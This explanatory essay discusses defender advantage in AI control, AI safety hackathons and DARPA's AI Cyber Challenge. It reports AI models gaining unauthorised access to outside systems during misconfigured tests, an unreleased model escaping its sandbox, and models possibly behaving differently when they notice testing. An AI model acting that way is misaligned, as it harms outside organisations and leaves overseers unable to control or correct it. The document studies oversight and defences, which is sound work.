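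Moulange classes attribution among the technologies that clearly favour defence, because it deters attackers and gives them no new way to do harm. This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. The argument is persuasive for states, which have territory and leaders that others can punish, but much less so for someone who expects to die in the attack or wants credit for it. Governments also have to convince attackers beforehand that tracing works, so a capability they keep entirely secret will deter very few of them.

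## What would it mean for defenders to hold the advantage in AI control?

In AI control, a company could remove the danger by switching off its own AI system, so the drawback of defence is mainly that it makes the system less useful. Checking the system's work takes computing power and staff time and causes delays, and the company withholds some tasks from the system entirely. Defenders hold the advantage if their safeguards are very likely to catch or block a harmful action and the company accepts the resulting loss of usefulness.

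Safeguards need to be more reliable when sabotage would do more damage. Suppose an AI agent's work is worth $10 million a year, safeguards reduce that by $2 million, and there is a 1% chance that the agent will attempt sabotage during the year. If successful sabotage would cost $1 billion, the expected loss without safeguards is $10 million, which equals the value of the work. Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts cut the expected loss to $500,000 and leave the company $7.5 million ahead. If sabotage would cost $100 billion, the same safeguards leave an expected loss of $50 million. The agent would be worth running only if the safeguards stopped more than 99.2% of attempts. Much of that loss would fall on people outside the company, so the company might accept weaker safeguards than the public would want.

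### What helps and hurts defenders

Defenders in AI control have options that a hospital lacks against a ransomware gang. They choose the AI system's environment, including which files, tools and networks it can reach. They can also test the system before trusting it with anything important, inspect how it works inside, and retrain it if they don't like what they find.

Defenders can also stop a model they catch misbehaving. All copies of a model are nearly identical, so catching one is a reason to stop them all. The speed of the response matters a great deal. If the copies together make one harmful attempt a minute and the company catches 99% of attempts, taking 30 minutes to stop them after the first alert gives a 26% chance that at least one attempt succeeds in that time. Taking one minute cuts that chance to 1%.

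On the other side, AI systems become more capable with each generation, so safeguards that worked on one model may fail on the next. Many copies can run at once, working faster than people can follow. For some harms, one success may be enough. For example, once a copy is running on somebody else's computers, the company can't stop or retrain it. People also can't review everything these systems do, so they rely on other AI systems to monitor them, and those monitors may have the same blind spots.

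Some of these strengths and weaknesses appear in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking tests built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of the models' activity and found three cases. In August, it found the fourth, which had happened seven months earlier, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

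Few victims of ordinary hacking have such complete records to search. But the advantage of choosing a system's surroundings depends on how well staff and contractors set them up. Seven months is also far too long if the aim is to prevent harm. The incidents are weaker evidence about the models' intentions, because the models had been told that nothing they were attacking was real.

### Where the comparison with hackers and pathogens breaks down

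A company doesn't know whether its AI system is an attacker, whereas a hospital knows that ransomware gangs exist. The company might pay for safeguards for years and stop nothing because the system never attempted an attack. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that alignment tests may be less informative if the model notices it is being tested. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that good scores may mean only that training taught a model to do well on the tests. Cotra also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

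Calculating an attacker's profit doesn't work as well for AI control either. Defenders can estimate what a criminal gains from a ransom and what an attack costs to launch, but they don't know what a misaligned system would want or how much risk of exposure it would accept. Unlike police, they can change the attacker's aims by retraining it, although they can correct only the problems they have noticed.

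The defender also funds the attacker's progress. When an AI company trains a more capable model because customers want one, it may be creating a more capable opponent. The same progress also gives the company better monitoring systems, so its advantage depends on the capability gap between the most capable model and the people and trusted AI systems that check it.

The comparison with pathogens holds for timing, since AI companies have their best chances while the system still runs on computers they control, just as biological defenders have theirs before a pathogen is released. If a copy of the system got out, the companies would lose most of the advantages they have over other defenders.

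### Watching, containing and inspecting AI systems

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a UK AI Security Institute report based on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Monitoring projects build tools that review a system's actions and alert people to anything suspicious. Containment projects limit what a system can access. Interpretability projects study a model's internal workings in the hope of finding harmful aims that its behaviour doesn't reveal. Independent reviewers check whether a company's safeguards are as good as it believes. Governments and philanthropists fund this kind of work, and volunteers built prototypes at an AI control hackathon in March 2026.

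OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how much time and computing power AI control can take. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. According to SmarterX, the pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, and lasted two weeks for the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This would take roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

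In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Later that month, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the company would no longer let frontier models reach the internet during training.

Under the new arrangements OpenAI describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before the public can. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough for its next use. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表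 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

The automatic stop may matter more than the 35 seconds. If an alert takes up to 30 minutes and someone then has to decide what to do, carrying out the order quickly shortens the total delay only slightly. An automatic stop removes the wait for a decision, but only for the one kind of incident it covers.

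The 20% figure is a rare public measure of how much a company will spend on monitoring. To judge whether defenders hold the advantage, OpenAI would also need to know what share of harmful actions the monitoring catches. The two pauses show that a company can stop its own training when something goes wrong, but each pause delays the company in a competitive industry, so it may hesitate to stop for an uncertain warning. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

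### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed) and that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

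The last layer is weakest where Anthropic would need it most, when a model is misaligned in all situations and nobody knows. The report says catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated in that case, compared with "likely to be mitigated" if Anthropic knows about the misalignment or it appears only in some situations.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than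 the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, defenders have the advantage for now mostly because the attacker is weak. Each more capable model will then erode that advantage unless safeguards improve at least as fast. A company could go a year without a serious incident and still end it in a worse position.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Access has since improved. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, with no veto over publication of their risk analysis.

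Giving reviewers more access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. A review that covers several companies makes it harder for one to look good by setting its own standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

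### Does control research target the wrong failures?

Some researchers think that even successful control would do little to prevent catastrophe. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2025) says he thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Control research concentrates on earlier systems, which have roughly human ability and can do valuable research. It aims to prevent them from scheming, which means deliberately working against their operators.

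Wentworth expects the early systems to produce "slop", research that looks convincing but is wrong, rather than work out how to make superintelligence safe, as is usually hoped. Researchers would have trouble noticing the errors, because they can't safely build a superintelligence to test the research. The company would believe it had solved the problem, build superintelligence and lose control of it. This could happen without any AI system scheming, in which case a monitor looking for sabotage would find nothing. Wentworth accepts 2–20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early systems scheme successfully, but thinks most of the total risk comes from other sources.

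Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of AI control, agreed in the comments on Wentworth's essay that these limitations were real, but they didn't convince him that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research was clearly worthwhile, and he counts getting useful research out of scheming systems as part of control. Another commenter argued that preventing early disasters would keep the world stable and give researchers more time to solve alignment.

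Extra time helps only if people use it well. Critics in the same discussion pointed out that companies could use controlled AI systems to build superintelligence faster, as well as to make it safe. One worried that preventing small disasters would also prevent the alarm that might make people cautious. Shlegeris answered that control isn't a complete plan. According to an earlier proposal he quoted, control can't keep vastly superintelligent systems safe, because it depends on a small enough capability gap between a system and whoever checks it. The proposal also says that companies should be very wary of building such systems.

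About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their main disagreement without debating it. Wentworth expects early scheming to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. The incidents of 2026 don't settle this. They make containment and monitoring look useful against mistakes as well as scheming, but Anthropic's four cases began with a faulty test and a false instruction.

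A commenter used invented numbers to compare research on control with research on aligning superintelligence. They assumed that the early systems have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that superintelligence has a 99% chance, and that each billion dollars spent on either problem multiplies the odds of surviving that stage by about 2.7. The commenter concluded that both deserve billions. But on these assumptions, the chance of surviving both stages starts at 0.9%, and the first billion raises it to 0.96% if spent on control and to 2.4% if spent on alignment. Alignment remains the better investment for roughly the first $7 billion.

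The answer depends on the assumptions. If the risk from superintelligence starts at 30%, alignment is the better investment for only about the first $1.4 billion. The model also treats the two stages as separate problems. But in Shlegeris's plan, the controlled systems would do much of the alignment research, so money spent on making them safe to use could also improve the odds in the second stage.

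## What do weekend hackathons produce?

A hackathon could give defenders a usable tool, a research result, or new people working in the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on risks from AI, and Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and fellowships, organised several hackathons in 2025 and 2026. They can name papers and careers that followed, but very few working defences.

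### The def/acc weekend

The def/acc hackathon ran from 21 to 23 November 2025. Halcyon Futures, which backs leaders working on a safe transition to advanced AI, sponsored it. More than 1,000 people took part online or at 15 local sites, according to a fundraising post for Apart, *How Apart Research would use marginal funding to scale AI safety talent* (JaimeRV, 2025). San Francisco drew 156 people and Montréal five.

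The London invitation, BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), justified the event in two sentences: "offensive ai capabilities spread in seconds. our defenses take years." The first is a fair description of software, since anyone can copy a model once its weights are public. But having a copy isn't enough to carry out an attack, as the beginners in the Active Site laboratory trial found.

A hackathon can shorten only a small part of the time it takes to get a defence from an idea to wide use. Suppose the whole process takes three years, and the first month is spent on a prototype. A team that builds the prototype in a weekend shortens the process by less than 3%. The other 35 months go on testing, persuading organisations to adopt the tool and keeping it working. A hackathon does much more good if it starts a project that nobody would otherwise have begun.

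The New York invitation listed three tracks:

- **Biosecurity:** DNA synthesis screening, pathogen surveillance and early warning.
- **Cybersecurity:** finding vulnerabilities automatically, testing critical infrastructure and moving C++ code to Rust.
- **AI control:** using trusted models to supervise untrusted ones, and sharing information about threats without exposing private data.

Teams there had 42 hours, including two nights, from the start of work to the deadline. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025) lasted one day in San Francisco, where teams had less than eight hours.

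The organisers' invitations for New York and Toronto advertised a prize total of $10,000, while Montréal's *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* advertised $20,000. During the weekend, JaimeRV put the total at over $20,000 from several sponsors, so the lower figure was probably an early total or one sponsor's share. A total of $20,000 is only about $20 per participant.

The other rewards may have mattered more. Each team received $400 in AI model credits, and BlueDot Impact promised everyone who submitted a project a place on its introductory course. The winning team would also get a funded place at BlueDot's incubator week, a five-day programme for people thinking of founding an organisation. It began eight days after the deadline. The Toronto invitation, Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon*, offered the incubator trip to "the most promising projects", which suggests that more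 than one team could go.

It is hard to find out what became of the winners. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* reports that 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from outside funders, but doesn't link any of them to the def/acc hackathon. It gives five examples of alumni's work, all concerning AI systems, such as testing whether models resist being shut down. One company could account for most of the money raised.

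### Later events on biosecurity and AI control

BlueDot and Apart ran the AIxBio hackathon with Cambridge Biosecurity Hub on 24–26 April 2026. Its four tracks covered DNA screening, early warning of pandemics, tools for biosecurity staff, and the security of benchtop machines that make DNA. It drew more than 550 sign-ups and 85 submissions, and over 40 reviewers wrote more than 220 reviews, according to the programme of CyberBio26, a workshop on the security of biological data and equipment. That averages between two and three expert reviews per submission.

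Kamil's *AIxBio Hackathon* announced $4,000 in prizes, but the organisers later gave the total as $6,000. The later figure is consistent with the Berlin invitation, which lists $1,000 for each of several tracks and $2,000 for the best projects overall. Apart Research's *AIxBio Hackathon 2026* (2026) also offered the winning Berlin team three months' access to a workspace and laboratory, which could be worth more than the cash to a team that wants to continue its work.

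An open biosecurity hackathon could produce something dangerous that its participants might not recognise. BlueDot Impact told people in Irvine, California, that they needed no biosecurity experience to take part. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes the precautions. The organisers rejected proposed tracks that would have directly tested ways to defeat biosafety measures. They planned to review every submission before making it public and to withhold code or data that could make misuse easier. Participants also had a session on how to recognise and disclose hazardous information.

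Rejecting topics in advance is probably the strongest of these precautions, because organisers can keep a risky file off their own website but can't make a remote team delete its copy. However, it can also keep defenders from learning where their screening fails. It didn't exclude all work on attacks. One winning entry, Capiti, examined whether AI-designed proteins could get past existing screening and proposed a defence.

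Apart Research ran the AI control hackathon of 20–22 March 2026 with Redwood Research, which founded the field. Teams could design safeguards, build tools for testing them, or look for weaknesses in existing ones. According to Apart's *AI Control Hackathon* (2026), the cash prizes totalled $2,000, half of it for first place. The best teams also got tickets and travel to a conference on AI control four weeks later, and a faster route into Apart's fellowship.

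Unlike an inducement prize, a hackathon prize goes to the best entry of the weekend even if none would stop an attack. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge gave its teams years to work rather than a weekend.

### From prototype to working defence

Teams at these events have to submit a written report, but not a tool that a defender could install. An AIxBio entry was a short write-up, with code and data where they applied, and an AI control entry was a research report. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* describes a hackathon that Apart held to produce AI safety companies. Even there, each team submitted a four-page report on the problem, the proposed solution and its risks. This is reasonable for a weekend, but it means judges reward promising ideas before anyone has tried to use them.

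A good prototype can still need a lot of work, as one of BlueDot Impact's longer programmes shows. Participants in its January 2026 project sprint spent five weeks on their projects, and BlueDot named Guido Bergman's aegish as one of the outstanding submissions. Aegish uses a language model to decide whether to allow each command that someone types into a Linux computer, warn the user or block it. Bergman tested nine models on 676 harmful commands and 496 harmless ones. Four caught more than 95% of the harmful commands, and all nine accepted at least 96.8% of the harmless ones.

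A 95% detection rate would let through about 34 of the 676 harmful commands, and an attacker who learned which ones could keep using them. Bergman added several protections after finding ways around aegish, but wrote that it was not secure enough for use against real adversaries. This is a useful result from five weeks' work, but a hospital that wanted to rely on aegish would still need someone to harden it, fit it to the hospital's systems and maintain it for years.

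AI has made prototypes much easier to build. In March 2026, BlueDot's Sam Dower advised people doing a 30-hour research sprint to leave all their coding to AI and spend the time choosing experiments and interpreting results. To check the code, Dower suggested asking the same model to summarise it and questioning it until they were satisfied. That may be enough for an experiment, but it is a weak check on a security tool, because attackers will look for the mistakes that the model and its user missed. If anyone can now build a prototype in a weekend, a hackathon has to offer something they couldn't get alone, such as experts who know which problems matter or a defender willing to try the result.

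*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) considers a similar objection to its call for more defence research, which is that the field may have enough defensive ideas but lack people to turn them into systems that organisations can use. If so, the money should go to deploying and maintaining tools and hardening them against the attacks that testers find. The paper accepts that this is part of the problem, but argues that better deployment can't make up for a shortage of open research that others can scrutinise. The objection is stronger for hackathons, because participants produce ideas in a weekend but do very little of the later work.

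*What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?* (Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb, 2020), a peer-reviewed study, followed projects from hackathons in many fields by looking for later activity in their code. A considerable number of teams kept working after the event. Winners were more likely to continue in the short term, but winning was not linked in the same way to continuing for longer. The projects that lasted tended to have teams with a range of skills, experience with their chosen technologies, and a plan to reach more users. Intense work soon after the event was associated with a lower chance of lasting.

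These are correlations, and continued activity in a project's code doesn't mean that anyone uses the result. Still, they suggest that a funder who wants lasting tools should consider the team and its plans as well as the judges' ranking. BlueDot's small grants are unlikely to sustain such tools on their own. BlueDot had made 77 of them by April 2026, worth a little over $50,000 in total, or about $650 each. Most paid for computing, and sprint participants couldn't use theirs to pay for their own time, which is mainly what maintenance requires. The incubator's grants of up to $200,000 could pay for that time, but only for the few teams that decide to found an organisation.

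Hackathon teams could avoid some of this by improving tools that defenders already use. The AIxBio organisers encouraged participants to contribute to existing open-source screening software, and the AI control event offered a track on ControlArena, a library for control experiments built by the UK AI Security Institute and Redwood. If a project's maintainers accept a contribution, its users benefit without having to adopt anything new. But someone has to review the contribution first, and a flood of submissions can quickly use up maintainers' time, as happened at curl.

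### Research results

Apart's figures for research look better than its record on tools. By November 2025, its 45 hackathons had attracted more than 5,000 participants and produced 485 research reports, according to JaimeRV. That is about ten participants per report, far more than would normally work together on one, so the participant total may include many people who signed up but submitted nothing. AIxBio had more than six sign-ups per submission.

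Smaller events suggest that a typical team has about three people. Apart Research reported 34 participants and 11 projects at an early hackathon. *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*, a local organiser's account of a later hackathon, gives costs of $104 per participant and $310 per finished report, which also implies about three people per report. If AIxBio teams were the same size, about 255 of its 550 sign-ups finished a project. Apart's large totals probably include many people who registered but submitted nothing, so they measure interest better than output.

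Hackathons produce far fewer published papers than reports. On its Meetup page, Apart Research says its hackathons led to 22 peer-reviewed papers, but JaimeRV credits the same number to 105 fellows, who each had four to six months of support. Even if all 22 had started as hackathon reports, fewer than 5% of the reports would have become papers, and most of the work would have come after the weekend. Between the hackathon and the fellowship, Apart runs the Studio, a programme in which selected participants spend four to six weeks turning an idea into a research proposal.

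A low rate is to be expected, because Apart designed its programmes to admit almost anyone at the start and keep only the most promising people and projects. Some of the work that came through was good. DarkBench, a test for manipulative behaviour by chatbots, was among the roughly 1.8% of submitted papers given an oral presentation at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have used another result, a method for detecting models that deliberately do badly on tests.

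Hackathons have also produced some useful research directly. Apart used them to create hundreds of tasks for METR's tests of AI systems, and results from another event contributed to a report on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The three winning teams from AIxBio presented posters on DNA screening at CyberBio26. Besides Capiti, the posters covered OliGraph, which screens large batches of short DNA pieces, and SplitScreen, a benchmark for comparing screening methods.

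Writing tests and benchmarks suits a weekend because the work divides into small, independent pieces. If 50 teams each write a test task and half are no good, the other half are still useful, whereas a hospital firewall built in 50 parts wouldn't work if half of them were no good. Tests and benchmarks let the people who build defences find out which ones work, though they don't stop attacks themselves.

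### People who join the field

Apart puts most emphasis on careers. JaimeRV counts 30 placements at more than 20 organisations and describes several people who moved into AI safety after taking part. Sami Jawhar joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. Zainab Ali Majid moved from digital forensics into AI security during Apart's fellowship and then founded the company Asymmetric Security.

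Cam Tice, a recent biology graduate, entered an Apart hackathon on deception by AI models and assembled a team that tested an idea in about 40 hours. In *Finding Deception in Language Models*, an account from the time of the event, Tice hoped that it would be "a launch pad for my career shift". Tice later founded Geodesic Research, which studies the safety of AI models that reason in writing. The hackathon plainly helped, but Tice was already trying to change careers and might have entered the field another way.

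Thirty placements are less than 1% of 5,000 participants. The true number of placements is probably higher, because Apart kept limited data on people at local sites, and organisers in Paris and elsewhere told Apart about several more. Some people may also have attended more than one event, which would make the rate per person higher.

The programmes are cheap enough that even a low placement rate could be worthwhile. JaimeRV estimates that a hackathon for 300 people costs about $12,500, a Studio place $1,000 and a fellowship $5,000. At those prices, 45 hackathons, 45 Studio places and 105 fellowships would cost about $1.1 million, or roughly $38,000 per placement, with the 22 papers as a further benefit. The total excludes free computing from partners and volunteers' time, but it may overstate the cost of the early events, which were much smaller.

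Whether that is good value depends on what the 30 people would have done otherwise. If 20 of them would have found similar jobs anyway, the cost of each additional person rises to about $113,000. Apart's figures don't include a comparison group, so the actual number can't be estimated from them. People who give up a weekend to work on AI safety are already more likely than most to end up in the field. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that Apart's fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years of career progress. That is a large benefit for one person, but it means the programme sped up a career, which is worth less than bringing in someone who would not otherwise have entered the field.

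Selecting people more carefully makes the results look better without making the event more effective. *Hacking away at p(doom)* describes a hackathon for potential founders that received over 160 registrations. The organisers interviewed the most promising applicants and admitted about 30 people. If several of the 30 later founded companies, that might only show that the organisers were good at spotting founders. Comparing them with rejected applicants wouldn't show whether the hackathon helped, since the organisers rejected those they thought less likely to succeed.

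A lottery for Studio places would give a fair comparison. Apart says it has more qualified applicants than it can support, so it could set a minimum standard, draw names from everyone who meets it, and check a year later what the people who were and weren't selected are doing. The main difficulty is getting enough participants. If 10% of applicants would enter the field without the Studio and 20% with it, Apart would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Studio supported 45 hackathon participants in its first year, and at that rate the trial would take more than four years. Several organisations could finish sooner by running it together, or Apart could measure a more common outcome, such as whether people are still working on their project after six months.

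## What did the largest prize for automated cyber defence achieve?

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge offered $29.5 million in prizes over two years to teams that built cyber reasoning systems. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems found most of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software and patched about two-thirds of all the planted flaws. People outside the teams found the systems hard to run, and by the time there was an easier way to run them, ordinary AI coding agents had become about as good as these systems at writing patches.

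### From artificial programs to real ones

DARPA had run an earlier contest of this kind, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Teams built systems that attacked and defended programs written for the contest, on an operating system designed for it. The company ForAllSecure won the $2 million first prize and turned its system, Mayhem, into a commercial product. Virtualization Review (2025) argues that the contest had less real-world effect than its successor, and attributes this to the limits of both the contest and the machine learning of the time. At least one member of the winning team, Tyler Nighswander, went on to compete in the AI Cyber Challenge with the company Theori.

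The new contest, which DARPA ran with the US health research agency ARPA-H, used open-source programs that people rely on, such as curl and the network tool Wireshark. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study written with the organisers and members of several teams, the finalists' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They faced 48 scored challenges from 24 projects. In 16 challenges a system had to search a whole program, and in the other 32 only a recent change. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on AI models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them new variations on old ones, so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

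DARPA paid out the prize money in stages. It gave $1 million to each of seven small businesses in March 2024 for their proposals, $2 million to each of the seven finalists that August, and $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million to the top three a year later. DARPA therefore paid about 70% of the money before the final, and the finalists could spend their $2 million on the remaining year of work. To accept that money, they had to agree to open-source their systems after the final, according to DARPA (2024).

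### How the scoring favoured defence

A system could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof of a flaw: an input that makes the program crash or misbehave | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether an automated security alert is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

For the first three, an immediate answer earned full points and a last-minute one earned half, so even the slowest correct patch was worth more than the fastest proof. A proof only had to trigger the flaw, so unlike in the Cyber Grand Challenge, teams had no reason to develop it into a working attack.

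The organisers based the points on how much developer time each submission would save or waste. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that advised them, had pressed for this. In its podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), OpenSSF's Jeff Diecks recalls telling them for two years to reward systems that don't make maintainers' lives harder.

DARPA also changed a rule that had held back systems that were good at patching. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw itself to get credit for patching it. In the final, a system could submit a patch without a proof, and the organisers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs. A patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could fail if a rival's proof triggered the same flaw in another way.

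The final scores show how much patching mattered. The totals below include points for bundles and verdicts:

| Team | Proofs | Patches | Total | Spent on computing and AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | $75,400 |
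| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | $7,800 |

The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for proving that flaws existed but finished sixth, because a software error stopped its system from submitting most of its patches. Across all seven teams, proofs accounted for only 29% of the points.

Wrong submissions also lose a team points, but not many. The penalties that Zhang and colleagues report fit a formula in which a team loses a fraction of its score on a challenge equal to the fourth power of its share of wrong submissions. If half are wrong, it loses 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If a tenth are wrong, it loses almost nothing. Suppose a system has ten correct submissions worth 40 points and adds five speculative patches, one of which is right and earns 6 points. Four of its 15 submissions are now wrong,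 which lowers its score by about 0.5%, so the total still rises to nearly 46. The four wrong patches would matter more to a maintainer who had to check all five.

Theori's system gambled in roughly this way. Only about 20 of its 63 patches were correct, and the 16.3-point penalty dropped the team from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money. The system still outscored four others, including Shellphish's, whose 11 patches were all correct.

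### What the systems found and patched

Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA had first announced 77% and 61%, which Axios and others repeated, because it believed there were 70 planted flaws. A recount found 63, but the numbers found and patched didn't change. DARPA describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that the systems identified, but it is a share of all 63; the systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

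In the semifinal, the competing systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. The average time to produce a patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final. The two rounds used different software, rules and budgets, and AI models improved in between, so the teams' work explains only part of the gain.

A defender who ran just one of the systems would have found and patched fewer flaws than these combined totals suggest. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, reports that its system found 28 flaws and patched 19. Much of the difference between teams came from system breakdowns. Preparing Wireshark for testing took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably stopped the Trail of Bits and Theori systems partway through the final. Lacrosse's system ran out of memory early and never recovered.

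To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried ordinary tools on the same flaws. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63. A standard coding agent, given proof of each flaw, correctly patched 33. They concluded that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. The contest therefore largely tested engineering, which matters for a tool meant to run unattended, but its ranking is a poor guide to which team had the best ideas.

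AI models helped most where fuzzing is weak. Six systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. In some cases the model read the source code to work out what a valid input looked like, such as a correctly encoded web address or a particular kind of PDF file, which random changes would almost never produce. Of the 22 flaws that only the systems found, 15 were in challenges limited to a recent change to the code. One of the best times to catch a flaw is before the change is released, because no user has installed it yet.

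Both methods failed on some infinite loops. A crash leaves a record of where the program was when it failed, but a program that runs forever gives a patching system much less to work from. Zhang and colleagues list seven Java flaws that no team patched, and four of them are infinite loops.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, and compared this with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. In *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney, the contest's manager, defines a success as any correct proof, patch, verdict or bundle. One flaw could produce several successes, so $152 isn't the cost of fixing a flaw. Even counting every success, the figure looks low. The teams spent $359,000 in total, and Zhang and colleagues' tables imply about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since Lacrosse's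 system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of one flaw.

The cost per patched flaw for a single system is a more useful figure for a defender. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 and produced 19 patches, or about $2,100 per patch. This includes the cost of searching for the flaws, but not the years of work that went into the system or the time a maintainer would need to review each patch.

### How many of the real flaws mattered?

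Because the contest used real programs, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, and the systems had written patches for 11 of the Java flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12.

OpenSSF then asked the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, which arranges security reviews for open-source projects, to handle the reports. The fund hired the firm Ada Logics to check each finding before any maintainer heard about it. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that there were 27 candidate issues by this stage and that the engineers reproduced all of them.

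Reproducing an issue shows that the program misbehaves, but doesn't show that an attacker could gain anything from it. For example, the makers of Apache POI, which reads Office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type when it processes a file, so they don't treat such errors as security problems. In other cases the project had already changed the code. Fuzzing had already found one of the issues, but the project hadn't fixed it. Woeste suggests that cyber reasoning systems should read a project's documentation and discard findings its maintainers wouldn't accept. The contest gave teams no reason to build this, because the organisers had decided in advance that every planted flaw counted.

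Some maintainers fixed flaws before receiving a report. Woeste thinks this was probably because the teams had given the projects their test programs, which found the same flaws again. If so, projects that kept the test programs can also run them on every future version.

### Why so few people could use the released systems

All seven teams published their code. But in March 2026, seven months after the final, Chin, Kim and colleagues reported in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". They found three causes:

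- **Duplicated infrastructure:** Each team had built its own supporting services, such as tools for tracking spending on AI models and testing patches. Each team therefore has to update its own version whenever an AI company or cloud provider changes something.
- **Dependence on the contest's cloud:** The systems were built to run on Microsoft cloud services that the organisers shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.
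- **Indivisible designs:** A user could not combine one team's flaw-finder with another team's patcher without rebuilding one of them.

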